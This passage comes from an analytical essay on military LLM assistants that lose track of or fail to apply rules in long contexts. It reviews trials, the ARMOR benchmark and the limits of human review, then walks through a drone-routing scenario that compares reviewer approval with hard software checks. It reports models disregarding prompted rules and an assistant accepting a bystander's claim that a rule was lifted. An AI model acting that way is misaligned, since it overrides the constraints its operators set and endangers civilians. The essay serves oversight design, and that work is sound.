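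The abstract also reports "disregard for prompted rules" among the wider problems, without giving a rate. This is the closest any published military trial comes to reporting a breached constraint, but a ten-minute scenario leaves little time for a model to lose track of a rule. If the breaches happened within one scenario, the models seem more likely to have failed to apply the rules than to have gradually lost them. The models, o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

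*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Palantir's AI platform could draft plans for a battalion. Senior military professionals wrote the scenarios. The abstract describes inconsistent outputs and trouble interpreting data but doesn't report how often plans broke a constraint.

The swarm experiment gives weak evidence that longer contexts didn't cause most of the failures. If they had, one might expect heavier token use to go with lower success, but Iannoli and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many tokens a model used and how often its missions succeeded. However, token use depends on the model and the mission as well as on the length of any one context, and mission success doesn't measure whether the model obeyed the rules.

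*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), another military benchmark, tests whether a model knows military rules, but not whether it retains them as new reports arrive. It has 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and each question stands alone. Of the 21 models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average score, 95.4%, but an assistant could answer every question correctly and still choose route B.

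The description of The Australian's *US Military AI Risks Going Rogue with ‘Context Rot’* (2 March 2026) says that US systems targeting Iran face invisible degradation that could lead to lethal errors. It attributes the discovery to a cyber security expert but doesn't name the expert or give a measurement. A website that lists articles about AI risk summarises the problem as dependence on continuing information from suppliers, which sounds more like software going out of date than a model neglecting early text. Without the expert's name, method or data, the claim can't count as evidence that US systems stop applying earlier rules.

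### Human review under time pressure

With both Agent Network and the drone assistant, a human makes the decisions. The Pentagon promises in its announcement, quoted by Defense One, that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This could prevent many breaches, because a crew member who read the 08:40 message remembers it even if compaction removes it from the assistant's context.

A reviewer who came on shift at 09:00 has no memory of the rule. Even someone who remembers it has to compare it with the route, and the screen may show only a name and a travel time. Davidovic argues that agents already decide what information to seek and how to interpret it before a person sees the result, so approval at the end leaves much of the judgement to the agent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that people tend to trust a system's recommendations too much, especially when they have little time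 to verify them. They also note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover systems that only support decisions.

The pace of recent operations makes careful review harder. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day. A single desk working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each, but the number of reviewers isn't public, so each target could get much more time.

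*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, November 2026) reported former officials' view that the systems had largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is a reason to doubt human review. It is also slight evidence against the idea that the trouble arose because earlier instructions had stopped having an effect, although former officials might not know if that had happened.

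In the CAE trial, participants paid the assistant relatively little attention, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy. A reviewer under pressure might therefore accept route B without checking, which is the usual worry about trusting machines too much, or might ignore the assistant and plan a route alone. Either way, the system would lack the reliable check it is supposed to have.

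CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends training and certifying operators and recording the system's errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement and want systems to preserve readable reasoning. These measures would make errors easier to investigate, but readable reasoning may not help much when someone is deciding whether to approve an engagement. The robot's reasoning mentioned the obstacle before the arm hit it, and that mention would probably have reassured a hurried reviewer.

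### Rule checks in software

A program can measure the distance from route B to the hospital, compare 600 m with 800 m and block the route in a fraction of a second. It doesn't have to rely on the assistant's description of its plan. The program that checked the robot's routes and the final check in STAR-Guard both worked this way.

Iannoli and colleagues use "guardrail prompts", which the software inserts into the model's context when, for example, a task is incomplete or the model calls its tools in an invalid order. These reminders may help, but the model can fail to act on them, as it can with any other text. The block on takeoffs without a positive altitude gives stronger protection because the model can't bypass it.

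A hard check still needs accurate measurements. The robot with both safeguards moved the obstacle in 8.1% of runs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the program works from an approximate picture of the scene. If the hospital's coordinates mark its front gate but the rule covers the whole site, the drone's program could approve a route that passes too close to a ward.

The check also needs the current rule. If someone entered 500 m at 08:00 and nobody entered the amendment, the program will approve route B. This may be worse than having no program, because the crew could take the approval as independent confirmation. Someone must also maintain the checks for every agent. Defense One quotes a defence official, not directly involved in Agent Network, who described enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents but said that keeping track of them is a major challenge.

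Many military rules can't be reduced to a distance either, which makes them harder to check than the drone's 800 m rule. One ARMOR question concerns the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A program can check a casualty estimate against a fixed limit, but deciding whether the harm is excessive takes judgement about the particular attack.

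The fourth premise is therefore false for a numerical rule if a program has the current number, measures the actual plan and can block that plan. The premise is much more plausible for rules that require judgement, which human reviewers would have to apply at the system's pace.

### The 09:30 request and its consequences

Suppose that in the crew's session the required distance from the hospital rose to 800 m because a medical helicopter was due at 09:40. The helicopter's approach crosses route A 300 m from the hospital and route B at 600 m, but doesn't reach route C. A crew member who has read the amendment must approve each route from the text on the screen, and a program then compares the route's waypoints with the distance someone has entered.

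| What goes wrong | What the screen shows | Crew member | Program set to 500 m | Program set to 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses the amendment in a long context, or the old figure wins | Route B, 13 min, outside the 500 m limit | Can notice the old figure | Allows B | Blocks B |
| It applies a school's 300 m limit to the hospital | Route A, 11 min, meets the 300 m limit | Can notice the wrong figure | Blocks A | Blocks A |
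| It reuses a plan from 08:20 | Route B, 13 min, approved earlier | May forget that the plan predates the amendment | Allows B | Blocks B |
| It can recite the rule but doesn't apply it | Route B, 13 min, hospital clearance 800 m | Sees the right figure and may approve | Allows B | Blocks B |
| Compaction has removed the rule | Route A, 11 min, fastest available | Has to remember a rule that the screen doesn't mention | Blocks A | Blocks A |
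| It accepts the driver's claim that the rule no longer applies | Route A, 11 min, hospital now empty | May believe the driver too | Blocks A | Blocks A |

When the assistant recites 800 m but proposes route B, the crew member sees the correct distance and approves the plan at 09:32. The program still has 500 m, so it allows the launch. At about 09:38 the drone crosses the helicopter's approach. The pilot breaks off the approach and circles, and the patient on board reaches the hospital several minutes late. The drone arrives at the survey point at 09:45, three minutes sooner than it would have by route C.

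If compaction removed the rule, the same outdated program would at first correctly block route A. Its message might report only that A passes closer than 500 m. The assistant would then propose the next fastest route, B, and the program would allow it. The crew would have good reason to trust B, having seen the system reject one route for safety and accept another, but the drone would still cross the helicopter's approach.

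Without any program, the driver's report could lead to the drone taking route A. If the hospital were empty, nobody there would see the drone pass 300 m away, but the helicopter would still be coming in with its patient. The driver couldn't have known about the helicopter, which is why the crew's first message left the decision to the liaison officer.

When the program uses the current minimum distance, it blocks both A and B, whatever caused the assistant to propose them. Its message can also restate the rule for the assistant: "Route B passes 600 m from the hospital. The minimum is 800 m until the liaison officer lifts it." With the rule immediately before its next answer, the assistant proposes route C. The drone takes off at 09:32 and reaches the survey point at 09:48, after the helicopter has landed.
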